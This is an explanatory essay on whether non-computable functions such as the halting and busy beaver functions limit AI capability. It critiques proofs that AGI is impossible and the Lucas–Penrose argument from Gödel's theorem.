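# Whether non-computable functions matter for AI capability

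## What it means for a function to be non-computable

A function is non-computable if no algorithm gives the right value on every input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in 1936 that such functions exist, and their work became the foundation of computability theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Some critics argue that no machine can reach human-level intelligence because there are functions that no machine can compute. The usual reply, the parity argument, is that humans cannot compute those functions either, so a machine does not need to compute them to match humans. In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks.

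Both the criticism and the reply depend on the term "non-computable", which is easy to apply too broadly. A calculation that would take longer than the sun will last can still be computable, and so can the answer to a question that mathematicians have failed to settle for nearly three centuries. Defining the term exactly takes a little mathematics.

### Functions and algorithms

A function assigns exactly one output to each input, whether or not anyone can work out what that output is. An algorithm is a finite list of mechanical steps that produces an output from an input. The two are easy to confuse because school arithmetic teaches every function together with a method for computing it. Multiplication, for example, is a function on pairs of numbers. Long multiplication is one algorithm for it, and repeated addition is another, much slower. They compute the same function because they give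 the same product for every pair.

A function can be defined without a method for computing it. For example, suppose a function assigns 1 to a computer program if the program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Every program does one or the other, so the function has a value for every program. But the definition doesn't include a way to find that value for a particular program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, last substantively revised in 2023) sets four conditions for a method to count as mechanical. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error, be something a human could carry out with only paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity from that person. Testing a formula of propositional logic by writing out its truth table meets all four conditions,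 but searching for a clever proof does not.

### Turing machines

Proving that no algorithm computes a function requires an exact definition of an algorithm. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, developed one by reducing what a person does when calculating on paper to its simplest steps. The resulting machine has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol or a blank, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter. The machine has unlimited time and tape, so it never fails for lack of time or memory.

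A very small one has two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 and 1, with 0 serving as the blank.

| State | Scanning 0 | Scanning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

In his 2020 survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces the machine's run on a blank tape. Starting in state A, the machine writes a 1 and moves right. It writes a second 1 and moves left, back to the first. It leaves that 1 unchanged and moves left, writes a third 1 and moves left again, then writes a fourth and moves right. It is now in state B on a square with a 1, and it halts. The run takes six steps, counting the halt.

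A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output on every input, and non-computable if no single Turing machine does.

Turing also showed how to turn any machine's table into a whole number. The table for his machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end becomes a number of 47 digits. Such a number can be written on a tape, so one machine can take a description of another as its input. Turing designed a universal machine that reads such a description and reproduces the described machine's behaviour. Similarly, a program on a present-day computer is a file that other programs can open. The proof that follows depends on machines being able to take descriptions of machines as input.

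### The halting function

The halting function h(p, x) equals 1 if program p eventually stops on input x, and 0 if it never stops. We can prove that h is non-computable by assuming an algorithm for it and deriving a contradiction.

1. Suppose there is a program H that always finishes and always returns the correct value of h(p, x).
2. Use H as a component of a new program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p would stop if its input were its own text. If H returns 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H returns 0, D stops.
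3. D is a program too, so it has a text. Call the text d, and run D on d.
4. Suppose D stops. It stops only when H has returned 0, which means "D never stops on d", so H was wrong.
5. Suppose instead that D runs for ever. H always finishes, so the endless loop is the only possible cause, and D enters the loop only when H has returned 1. That means "D stops on d", so H was wrong again.

Either way, H fails on at least one input, which contradicts the first step, so no such program exists. Programmers routinely run a program on its own text, though this may seem strange. For instance, they use a compiler to compile its own source code.

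The argument shows that no single program can test for halting correctly in every case. For any program that is meant to do this and always gives an answer, steps 2 and 3 produce a specific case that it gets wrong. Another program may get that case right, and a programmer could even patch the faulty tester with a line for it, but the patched tester would then get some other case wrong.

The difficulty in computing the halting function lies entirely in establishing its zeros, the cases where a program never stops. If a program does stop, anyone can find this out by running it for long enough. But no amount of running can show that a program never stops, because it might still stop later.

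A problem is undecidable if it asks a yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases, called instances, and the answers form a non-computable function. The halting problem is the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s, though writers usually credit it to Turing. Turing proved a closely related result, that no general process can tell from a machine's number whether the machine will go on printing digits forever.

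### More functions than programs

A shorter proof that non-computable functions exist uses counting. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so all programs can be put in one infinite list, ordered from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length.

Even the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number cannot all be put in a numbered list, as programs can. Given any list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on of these functions, the function g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n) differs from f₁ at the input 1, from f₂ at the input 2, and so on, so it is missing from the list. There are therefore more functions than programs, and since each program computes at most one function, most functions have no program that computes them.

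Most non-computable functions hardly matter for an argument about intelligence, because they have no description. Descriptions, like programs, are finite strings, so in any one language there are only as many descriptions as whole numbers, and there are more non-computable functions than that. Nobody could ask a machine or a person for the values of a function that has no description, because nobody could specify which function they wanted. The halting function is a more serious case. It has a one-line definition and programmers would find its values very useful, but it is still non-computable.

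### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó wanted simple examples of non-computable functions, and in 1962 he found one that produces definite, checkable numbers. Fix a number of states, n, and consider every two-symbol Turing machine with n states. There are finitely many, (4n + 1)²ⁿ by the convention that Aaronson uses. Start each on a blank tape. Some run for ever; throw those away. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the remaining machines takes before it halts. (Radó also defined a variant that counts the 1s left on the tape.)

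Mathematicians know five values of the Busy Beaver function. For about 35 years they had only a lower bound for the fifth, until *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs et al., 2025) gave a computer-verified proof of its value.

| States (n) | Machines with n states | S(n) | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | immediate from the definition |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó |
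| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | Lin and Radó |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 | Brady |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 | Blanchard and colleagues |

The two-state machine described earlier runs for six steps, the most of any two-state machine that halts. After n = 5, the values of S(n) are too large to write in ordinary notation. S(6) is larger than a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is the value of another tower, one made of 65,536 twos.

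An algorithm for S could be used to solve the halting problem. To decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape, one would compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it is still running after that, it has outlasted every n-state machine that halts on a blank tape, so it will never halt. The same method works for any other input, because one can build a slightly larger machine that first writes the input on the tape and then runs the original machine. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no algorithm computes S.

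The same reasoning shows that S(n) has no computable upper bound. Aaronson notes that any such bound would also work as a time limit. He also proves the stronger result that, for every computable function f, S(n) exceeds f(n) for all sufficiently large n. A machine can write n on its tape using only about log n states, compute f(n) with a fixed number of further states, and then idle for more than f(n) steps before halting. For large n this takes far fewer than n states, so S(n) must exceed f(n).

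People can still find particular values, as the table shows, but no single method finds all of them. Aaronson explains in a later blog post, *Busy Beaver Updates*, that to be sure of a value, one must prove that every machine still running will never stop, and no systematic procedure finds all those proofs.

### Why a single question is never non-computable

Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a table can list each input with its correct output. Looking up an input in that table is an algorithm that always gives the right answer. The table's size doesn't affect whether the function is computable, though it greatly affects how hard the table is to build.

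This holds even for parts of non-computable functions. The five known busy beaver values form a finite table, and a program that looks them up computes S for n from 1 to 5. The halting function, restricted to programs of at most a thousand characters running on their own text, is also computable, although nobody has the table. The earlier proof doesn't contradict this, because a program D that used the table would have to contain it, making D much longer than a thousand characters and so outside the table's range.

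The extreme case is a function with one input. No one has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let G be the function that returns 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. G is computable because either a program that just prints 1 or a program that just prints 0 computes it, though nobody knows which.

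A function is computable if a correct program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program that is. Many people find this unsatisfying at first because they expect a program that works the answer out. Constructivist mathematicians would also object, since they accept that something exists only when there is a method for finding it, but standard computability theory uses classical logic, which doesn't require one. Under the standard definition, not knowing a single fact is never a case of non-computability. A function is non-computable only when no algorithm gives the correct answers for a whole family of questions.

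A function with infinitely many inputs can also be computable without anyone knowing which program computes it. Let f(n) be 1 if the decimal digits of π contain at least n fives in a row, and 0 if not. Either π contains runs of fives of every length, in which case f is always 1, or there is a longest run, in which case f is 1 up to that length and 0 afterwards. Each of these possible functions has a trivial program, so f is computable, although nobody currently knows which program is the right one.

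Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if a certain machine never halts. The machine tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues report a version with 25 states. Whether it halts is a single instance of the halting problem, with a single answer. A general halting algorithm would give that answer, as it would for every other machine. Because no such algorithm exists, mathematicians have to work on the conjecture directly, and they may succeed.

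People often mistake a question that a given set of axioms cannot settle for a non-computable one. For example, a 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts only if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms cannot prove the value of S(748) if they are consistent. Yet S(748) is a specific whole number, so some program prints it, and a stronger set of axioms might prove its value. Non-computability means that no single method works for every case in an infinite family.

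### Two Church–Turing theses

The results so far apply to Turing machines. Extending them to people, or to physical devices in general, requires a further claim, and two quite different claims have almost the same name.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to calculate, and Turing had such a clerk in mind. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) lists five assumptions he made about the clerk. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine what the clerk does next. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once, shift attention only a limited distance at a time, and change only one symbol at a time. The number of relevant states of mind is finite. A Turing machine can copy, step by step, anything done within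 those limits.

Logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis almost universally. They cite Turing's analysis and the fact that several very different definitions of calculability from the same period pick out exactly the same functions. Whether the thesis can be proved is less clear, since it equates an informal notion with a formal one. Turing thought it could not be, and wrote of a closely related claim that its status was "something between a theorem and a definition".

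The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical system computes a non-computable function. It covers all of nature, not just people following rules. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version in 1985, and several versions of differing strength now exist. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish the claim that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour from the weaker claim that physical *computing* systems compute only computable functions. The thesis as used here is closer to the weaker claim.

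The thesis about people does not imply the thesis about nature, because Turing's argument rests on the limits of a human clerk, which other systems need not share. For example, a device that changed an unlimited number of symbols at the same moment would violate the fourth assumption. It might still compute nothing new, but showing that would require a different argument. The agreement among definitions does not establish the thesis about nature either, because all of them were attempts to capture what a person can do by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "equivalence fallacy" for inferring a limit on all machines from that agreement.

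An imaginary machine could compute the halting function by working ever faster. It performs its first operation in one second, the next in half a second, the next in a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many within two seconds. It writes 0 in an answer square, simulates a given Turing machine, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the simulated machine halts. After two seconds, the square holds the correct value of the halting function. Logicians call computing non-computable functions hypercomputation. This machine would do it without contradicting the Church–Turing thesis, since no clerk could work that way.

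István Németi and colleagues in Budapest have described a relative of this machine that they believe is consistent with general relativity. An ordinary computer runs forever on Earth while an observer travels into a slowly rotating black hole, and only a finite time passes for the observer. Copeland and Shagrir call the proposal highly controversial. They know of no evidence that even the strongest physical thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it premature to declare it true. Turing's student Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic device that works in discrete steps, provided there is a lower limit on the size of its parts and an upper limit on the speed of its signals. His argument does not cover systems that vary continuously. In *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, Copeland and Sylvan accept Turing's conclusion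 about the human clerk but treat the limits of physical computation as an open empirical question, which seems right.

The Church–Turing thesis covers only what can be done by following fixed rules, and people do a good deal else. Inferring from it that all mental processes are Turing-computable is a common mistake, known as the Church–Turing fallacy. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes finding a perfect example of it in a new reference work, in an entry under the philosopher's own name. The physical thesis is less secure, but if it is true it does apply to the mind, at least if thinking is something the brain does, because the brain is a physical system.

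## The argument that a machine need only match humans

The halting theorem, which Turing proved in 1936, shows that no machine can correctly answer every question about other machines. The parity argument grew out of his 1950 reply to the inference that people have an ability machines lack because they can see why any machine that tries must fail.

### Turing and the mathematical objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered nine objections to machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) treats the game mainly as an illustration within this longer argument.

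Turing called one of the nine the mathematical objection. The interrogator describes some machine in a standard notation and asks, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" For any machine that plays the game, there is a description for which it gives a wrong answer or never answers. The description must be tailored to the machine being questioned, just as program D in the halting proof contained the tester it defeated. The objectors hold that the human intellect has no such weakness.

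Turing replied that this last claim "has only been stated, without any sort of proof". He still thought the objection deserved a fuller answer, because catching a machine in a definite error gives people a feeling of superiority. He discounted that feeling because people often answer questions wrongly themselves, and because the person who catches the machine has beaten only that machine, not all machines at once. Another machine may answer the same question correctly.

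His answer is more modest than many later versions, because he claimed only that nobody had shown that humans don't fail on the same questions, not that they do fail.

### The four premises

The parity argument goes further than Turing did, because it asserts that humans compute no non-computable function. In full it has four premises.

| Premise | Claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
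| Target | AGI need only match humans across the range of cognitive tasks | A machine could equal humans and still not be AGI |
| Human limit | Humans compute no non-computable function | Humans may do something that no algorithm can do |
| Function | For every human skill, some function leads from what a person has sensed to what the person does | Computability theory has nothing to say about some skills |
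| Reach | Engineers can build programs for the functions needed, or machines can learn them, with feasible resources | A suitable program exists, but nobody will ever have it |

For a translator, the function premise implies that a function maps everything she has read and heard to the sentence she writes next. By the human limit premise, that function is computable, so some program would write what she writes. By the reach premise, engineers can find such a program, or one close enough to it, and run it on hardware they can afford. If the same holds for every other human skill, a machine can do everything humans do, and by the target premise such a machine is AGI.

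People use the argument in two ways, which need different premises. The defensive use answers critics who say that machines can't equal humans because no algorithm computes the halting function. The reply is that this theorem doesn't put humans above machines unless humans can compute the halting function. This reply needs only the target premise and Turing's point that nobody has shown humans to be exempt. It doesn't need the function premise, because even if some skills turned out not to be functions, a theorem about functions still wouldn't show that humans are ahead.

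In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book, William Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition non-computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. This puts the burden of proof on those who say cognition is non-computable, but the lack of an accepted proof doesn't show that cognition is computable, let alone that anyone will find the program.

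The constructive use of the argument claims that a machine can do everything humans do, and it needs all four premises. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's case against AGI, attacks a common version: brains are physical systems, physical systems are computable, so in principle a computer can do anything a brain does. This version relies on a strong form of the physical Church–Turing thesis to support the human limit premise. It also leaves out the reach premise, because it only covers what a computer can do in principle. A function is computable if a correct program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program that is, as with the Goldbach function.

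Landgrebe and Smith object that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that AGI would have to reproduce. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport replies that they have shown at most a practical impossibility. Others have tried to prove that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, which would defeat the reach premise. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a flaw in one such proof. None of these disputes affects the defensive use, but someone who wins the defensive argument can easily go on to talk as though they had also won the constructive one.

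### What counts as matching humans

The target premise, that AGI need only match humans, depends on how one defines AGI. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. They add that academics have not agreed on exactly what would qualify. Definitions of this kind make the premise true because they require only that a machine match humans.

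The argument is still somewhat vague about which humans the machine must match. A machine that equalled the best chemist at chemistry, the best translator at translation and so on would surpass every individual person. But it would need only functions that some human already computes, and if the human limit premise holds for each of these people, those functions are all computable.

A machine can also match humans without reproducing their exact output. Turing made this point about the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose exact answers a digital computer could not predict. If asked for the value of π, the digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a machine that matches a doctor must diagnose equally well, but it needn't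 use the same words or make the same mistakes.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Some definitions make no reference to humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a score for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ that can give the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale with a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

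Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because K is non-computable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for the job requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever, leaving it unclear whether they would do the job.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. AIXI too is non-computable, because choosing an action requires determining which of infinitely many programs would produce those observations, and some of them run forever without producing any output.

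Humans also fall short of AIXI. If the human limit premise is true, no person can make AIXI's choice in every situation, and limited memory and attention would stop people long before computability did. So anyone who defines AGI as AIXI can prove that no ordinary computer will be AGI, but by the same definition no human has general intelligence either. The target premise is false under this definition, and the proof doesn't settle whether machines can match humans.

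The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that humans are not general intelligences. His claim has some merit, since a person needs years of training for one profession and more training to move to another. If he is right, "general" and "human-level" are different targets, and the argument that a machine need only match humans applies only to the human-level one.

The universal score is also not fully universal, because K depends on the programming language used to measure length. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of definitions, notes that a suitable choice of language (strictly, of universal machine) can make any software agent optimal. For an agent that does nothing, for example, one can design a language in which the shortest programs describe environments that reward doing nothing, and these environments then dominate the sum. *The Relativity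 of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that general intelligence has no meaning apart from a stated range of tasks, the frequency of each task, a standard of success and a budget of resources. On that view, the target premise is one such choice, with the tasks that people face, about as often as they face them, and human performance as the standard of success.

Hutter also proved a theorem about a computable relative of AIXI, which shows that a computable procedure can be far from feasible. The theorem assumes limits on a program's length, its computing time per action, and the length of a proof. Hutter constructs a single program that is at least as intelligent, by a measure he defines, as any program that meets the first two limits and has a proof, within the third, that it never overestimates how well it will do. The construction first lists every string of the permitted proof length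 and keeps those that are valid proofs. For proofs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of ordinary text, there are 2^1000 strings, a number with 302 digits. No computer could finish this step, although the program's instructions are explicit.

### Doing better than humans

The target premise covers only machines that match humans. Many people expect AI to surpass humans, which might seem to require non-computable functions.

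Human performance is far below the limit of what algorithms can do. Chess has finitely many positions, so a table could in principle list the best move in each one, and perfect play is therefore computable. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s without needing such a table. Speed alone would also take a machine past human performance. A machine that matched a good engineer but ran a thousand times faster would do in a day what takes the engineer almost three years, while computing the same functions.

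A superhuman machine would have to compute a non-computable function only if it had to solve every case of an undecidable problem, such as determining, for every program, whether it will halt. No human meets that standard, and a machine could settle far more cases than any person has without meeting it either.

However, the parity argument supports only the conclusion that machines can match humans. Anyone who claims that machines will surpass humans needs separate grounds, such as the example about speed.

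### Putting a human in place of the algorithm

Several recent works claim to prove that AGI is impossible. A simple way to test such a proof is to replace "algorithm" with "human" throughout and see whether it still works. If it does, it also proves that humans lack general intelligence. Humans plainly have as much general intelligence as human-level AGI requires, so the proof must contain an error. If it no longer works, the step that fails shows which assumption about humans the proof depends on. The test usually shows where to look for the error, though it doesn't identify the error by itself.

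Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks new and previously unknown functional capabilities. They claim a formal proof that no algorithm can demonstrate a functional capability it did not have at the start. They say AI models can show only existing capabilities and combinations and permutations of these, and conclude that no algorithm can be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport.

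Applied to humans, the claim becomes that no person can demonstrate a capability that was not already present in that person at the start. Whether this is true depends on what "present" means. If a capability is present whenever the system would eventually show it given the right experience, then physics was already present in the newborn Einstein. The claim is then close to a tautology for people and machines alike, and humans are not creative either. If a capability is present only when the system can use it now, then a baby acquires new capabilities by growing up. A learning program that loses every game on its first day and wins most of them after a month of practice also acquires new capabilities, so machines can be creative too.

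The term "combination" also covers much more than it may seem to. For example, every program is a combination of a few basic instructions, and every novel is a combination of letters and spaces.

Turing had already used the substitution to answer a similar objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". He asked who can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A result can be implicit in what people already know and still be new to them. For example, the rules of chess determine which opening moves are best, but people have been working out the answer for centuries.

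In an interview with Mind Matters (2025), recorded before his paper appeared, Mappouras said that he saw no path to AGI but wanted to avoid a definition that made it impossible. If "present" is read broadly, the paper's definition and theorem together imply that AGI is impossible.

### The Infinite Choice Barrier

Max Schlereth has published a series of papers that claim to prove AGI mathematically impossible, and he summarises the argument in a forum post, *The Infinite Choice Barrier*. He defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level, but his theorem is about the best possible answer, not human performance. It states that for any computable policy and any margin of error ε greater than zero, there is some problem on which the policy's answer is at least ε away from the best possible one. The set of problems must be infinite and one that no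 algorithm can list.

The theorem rules out perfect performance, but the definition asks only for human-level performance. Humans fail the theorem's standard too, because on some problems a person's answer is noticeably worse than the best one. A person can fail this standard and still be generally intelligent, and so can a machine.

The proof also has a flaw unrelated to humans, which is that it misapplies Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it prints 0 on every input, though plenty of programs do. Schlereth's post treats "is within ε of the best answer on every problem" as a non-trivial property and infers that no program has it. But if no program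 had it, the property would be trivial by definition, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply.

The conclusion does hold if the problems are chosen so that the right answers are the values of the halting function, because every program gets some of those values wrong. But this is just the halting theorem again, and the parity argument already includes a reply to it.

Schlereth argues that his barrier implies three further limits, one of which is that an algorithm cannot invent a concept outside its finite set of symbols. On this view, an AI trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But Einstein also wrote with a finite alphabet. New concepts come from new arrangements of old symbols, and a universal Turing machine with only two symbols can imitate a machine with any number of symbols by encoding them.

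The next proposed limit is that an algorithm cannot construct a new "frame", a set of symbols with rules for using them. But a program can write new rules and then run them, just as a universal machine follows whatever table is written on its tape. Whether any program will find *good* new rules is a serious question about reach, which the theorem doesn't settle.

The last limit concerns quantities with extremely uneven distributions, such as the profits of new ventures, where a few enormous values can make the average infinite. Schlereth claims that entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then becomes undefined and learning cannot converge. His formula makes the probability of a value x proportional to x^(−α) with α at most 1, but no such distribution exists over an unlimited range, because the probabilities add up to infinity. If α instead describes how fast the chance of exceeding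 x falls, the average is indeed infinite for α between 0 and 1, but the entropy is finite and a learner can still estimate the median from examples. In any case, a human investor faces the same distribution as the machine and has no finite average to use either.

The formal paper in the series, Schlereth (2025), restates the frame argument as the claim that no system can decide from within whether its own frame is adequate. This seems to be true of people. Physicists used Newton's absolute time for about two centuries, and they had no test within his theory that could show it was wrong. The behaviour of light eventually gave them reason to doubt it. A machine connected to instruments could receive the same evidence.

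Schlereth has since published a version of his formalisation checked by Coq, a program that verifies proofs. Such a check can establish that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, but not that those definitions describe human or machine intelligence.

Another argument applies the halting problem to asking questions. A person can respond to any answer with "why?", so the programmer of a human-level machine would need a rule for when it should stop asking. According to the argument, no rule works for every input, so nobody can program human-level intelligence. The same reasoning would imply that people can't be intelligent without a perfect rule for when to stop asking, which they don't have. They stop because they are bored, tired or have something else to do. A program can stop after ten questions or when its time runs out. Like people, it will sometimes stop too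 early, but it doesn't need a general test for halting.

### The reply that humans do it anyway

Defenders of these proofs answer the substitution test by saying that humans demonstrably do what the proofs rule out, so the proofs can't apply to them. Schlereth points to Einstein's abandonment of absolute time, to entrepreneurs who turn losses into advantages, and to moral decisions made without clear rules. He writes that algorithms compute decidable problems, while "humans decide non-computable ones - and may still be wrong". Mappouras and Rossides end by discussing what their result means for the origins of human intelligence, which suggests that they too regard humans as an exception.

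This answer is logically possible. If a proof implies that algorithms can't be creative, and humans are creative, then either the proof is mistaken, as the critics conclude, or humans are not algorithms. The authors conclude that humans are not algorithms, but their examples are not enough to support this.

The examples are single achievements, and a single achievement, like the answer to Goldbach's conjecture, is always computable. To show that humans escape the halting theorem, one would need reason to believe that they succeed on every case of an undecidable problem, which no list of past discoveries could provide. Schlereth's concession that humans may be wrong further weakens the comparison, because the comparison requires algorithms never to err but requires humans only to reach some decision, which a program that tosses a coin can also do.

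The argument also depends on the assumption that whatever Einstein did was not the running of an algorithm. His leap to ideas that no one had derived from Newton's physics doesn't establish this, because an algorithm that forms and tests guesses can also reach ideas that don't follow from its starting beliefs. Without independent evidence that humans are not algorithms, the conclusion rests on that assumption rather than on the proof. The assumption contradicts the human limit premise and, if thinking is something the brain does, the physical Church–Turing thesis as well.

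Even if brains do something non-computable by physical means, AGI would not be impossible, because engineers might build other devices that do it too. *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* starts from Roger Penrose's argument, built on Gödel's theorem, that Turing machines can't achieve AGI, and proposes that AGI systems should be non-computable. To rule out machines of every kind, one would have to show that humans can do something no algorithm can, and that nothing people build could ever do it. J. R. Lucas and Penrose tried to prove the first claim.

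## Whether humans compute any non-computable function

The human limit premise, that humans compute no non-computable function, has had serious opponents. The logician Kurt Gödel was inclined to think that the human mind surpasses every machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others have since tried with different arguments. Still others have looked for physical processes, in the brain or elsewhere, that no Turing machine could reproduce.

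### Finite lives and idealised people

The behavior of actual people is computable, but only in a trivial sense, because their lives are finite. Someone who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds, and there is a limit to how many different things she can perceive or do in each one. If what she does is a function of what she has perceived, a finite table could list every course her experience might take, together with her response. Every function with finitely many inputs is computable, so this one is too. *Supermachines and Superminds* makes the related point that all known organisms, including humans, are likely to be finite state machines, which have only a fixed number of possible states.

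Real computers also have limited memory and eventually break down, so strictly speaking none can multiply every pair of whole numbers. People say a computer can multiply because its program would keep working if someone kept adding memory. To compare people with Turing machines, one has to idealise people in the same way and ask what a person could do with unlimited time, paper and memory.

If the idealised person only follows fixed rules, the Church–Turing thesis implies that she can calculate only what a Turing machine can. The dispute is therefore about an idealised person who also uses insight, for example to choose new axioms. Gödel criticised Turing's assumption that a human calculator has finitely many relevant states of mind. Hertel's slides *Hypercomputing Minds* (2020) quote his objection that the number may be finite at every stage but grow towards infinity as the mind develops.

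Growth alone doesn't let a mind compute more than a Turing machine can, though. A program that writes notes on its tape and consults them later also passes through an unlimited number of configurations. To do that, the mind would have to develop in a way that no algorithm could produce. Gödel suggested the discovery of ever stronger axioms in set theory as a possible case, but he admitted that nobody understood the process well enough to define it.

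### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof exact enough for a machine to check any proof, and so to list all the theorems. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that covers elementary arithmetic, an arithmetical sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F does not prove G(F), so G(F) is true. His second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

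If no machine can print exactly the arithmetical statements that an idealised mathematician would ever prove, then no Turing machine can reproduce the mathematician's behaviour. The function that assigns 1 to those statements and 0 to all others would be non-computable, because a program that computed it could be used to go through all statements in order and print the ones assigned 1.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered the case in which a machine prints exactly the statements that a mathematician can prove, and all of them are true. The machine's output then corresponds to a consistent formal system, and the system's consistency is a true arithmetical statement. By the second incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove that statement, so the mathematician can never prove it either. Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are arithmetical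 problems that no human could ever solve. He preferred the first option, but claimed to have proved only that at least one of the two holds.

Anyone who accepts the human limit premise can take the second option, that some truths of arithmetic are permanently out of reach. This may be disappointing, but it is not contradictory.

### Lucas and Penrose

In a paper published in 1961, Lucas tried to rule out the second option. His argument has four steps.

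1. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine is an exact model of Lucas's mathematical mind. The statements the machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G(F).
3. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. Lucas can therefore do something that the machine can't, so it is not a model of his mind.

If an opponent adds G(F) to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

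The third step is the weak one, as Hilary Putnam had pointed out in 1960 in reply to an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that conditional statement too, so to go further than the machine, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. He may have good reason to think so for a short list of familiar axioms. But a system that captured everything a mathematician can prove would be very complicated, and he might not know whether it was consistent. Even experts have misjudged short lists. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902, and Alonzo Church's first system of logic, from 1932, also turned out to be inconsistent.

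Lucas replied that an inconsistent machine would not be a model of a mind, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, and people don't assert everything. When they find a contradiction in their beliefs, they correct it. But a program can also hold conflicting beliefs, fail to draw most of their consequences, and revise them when it finds a conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that the argument fails if human minds are inconsistent or if nobody can establish that they are consistent.

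Paul Benacerraf showed in 1967 that a person who is a machine can't know both which machine she is and that this machine proves only truths. She could still be a machine whose program she will never identify, or one whose program she could read without being able to tell that everything it proves is true. Either case would limit what she can know about herself, but wouldn't show that she isn't a machine.

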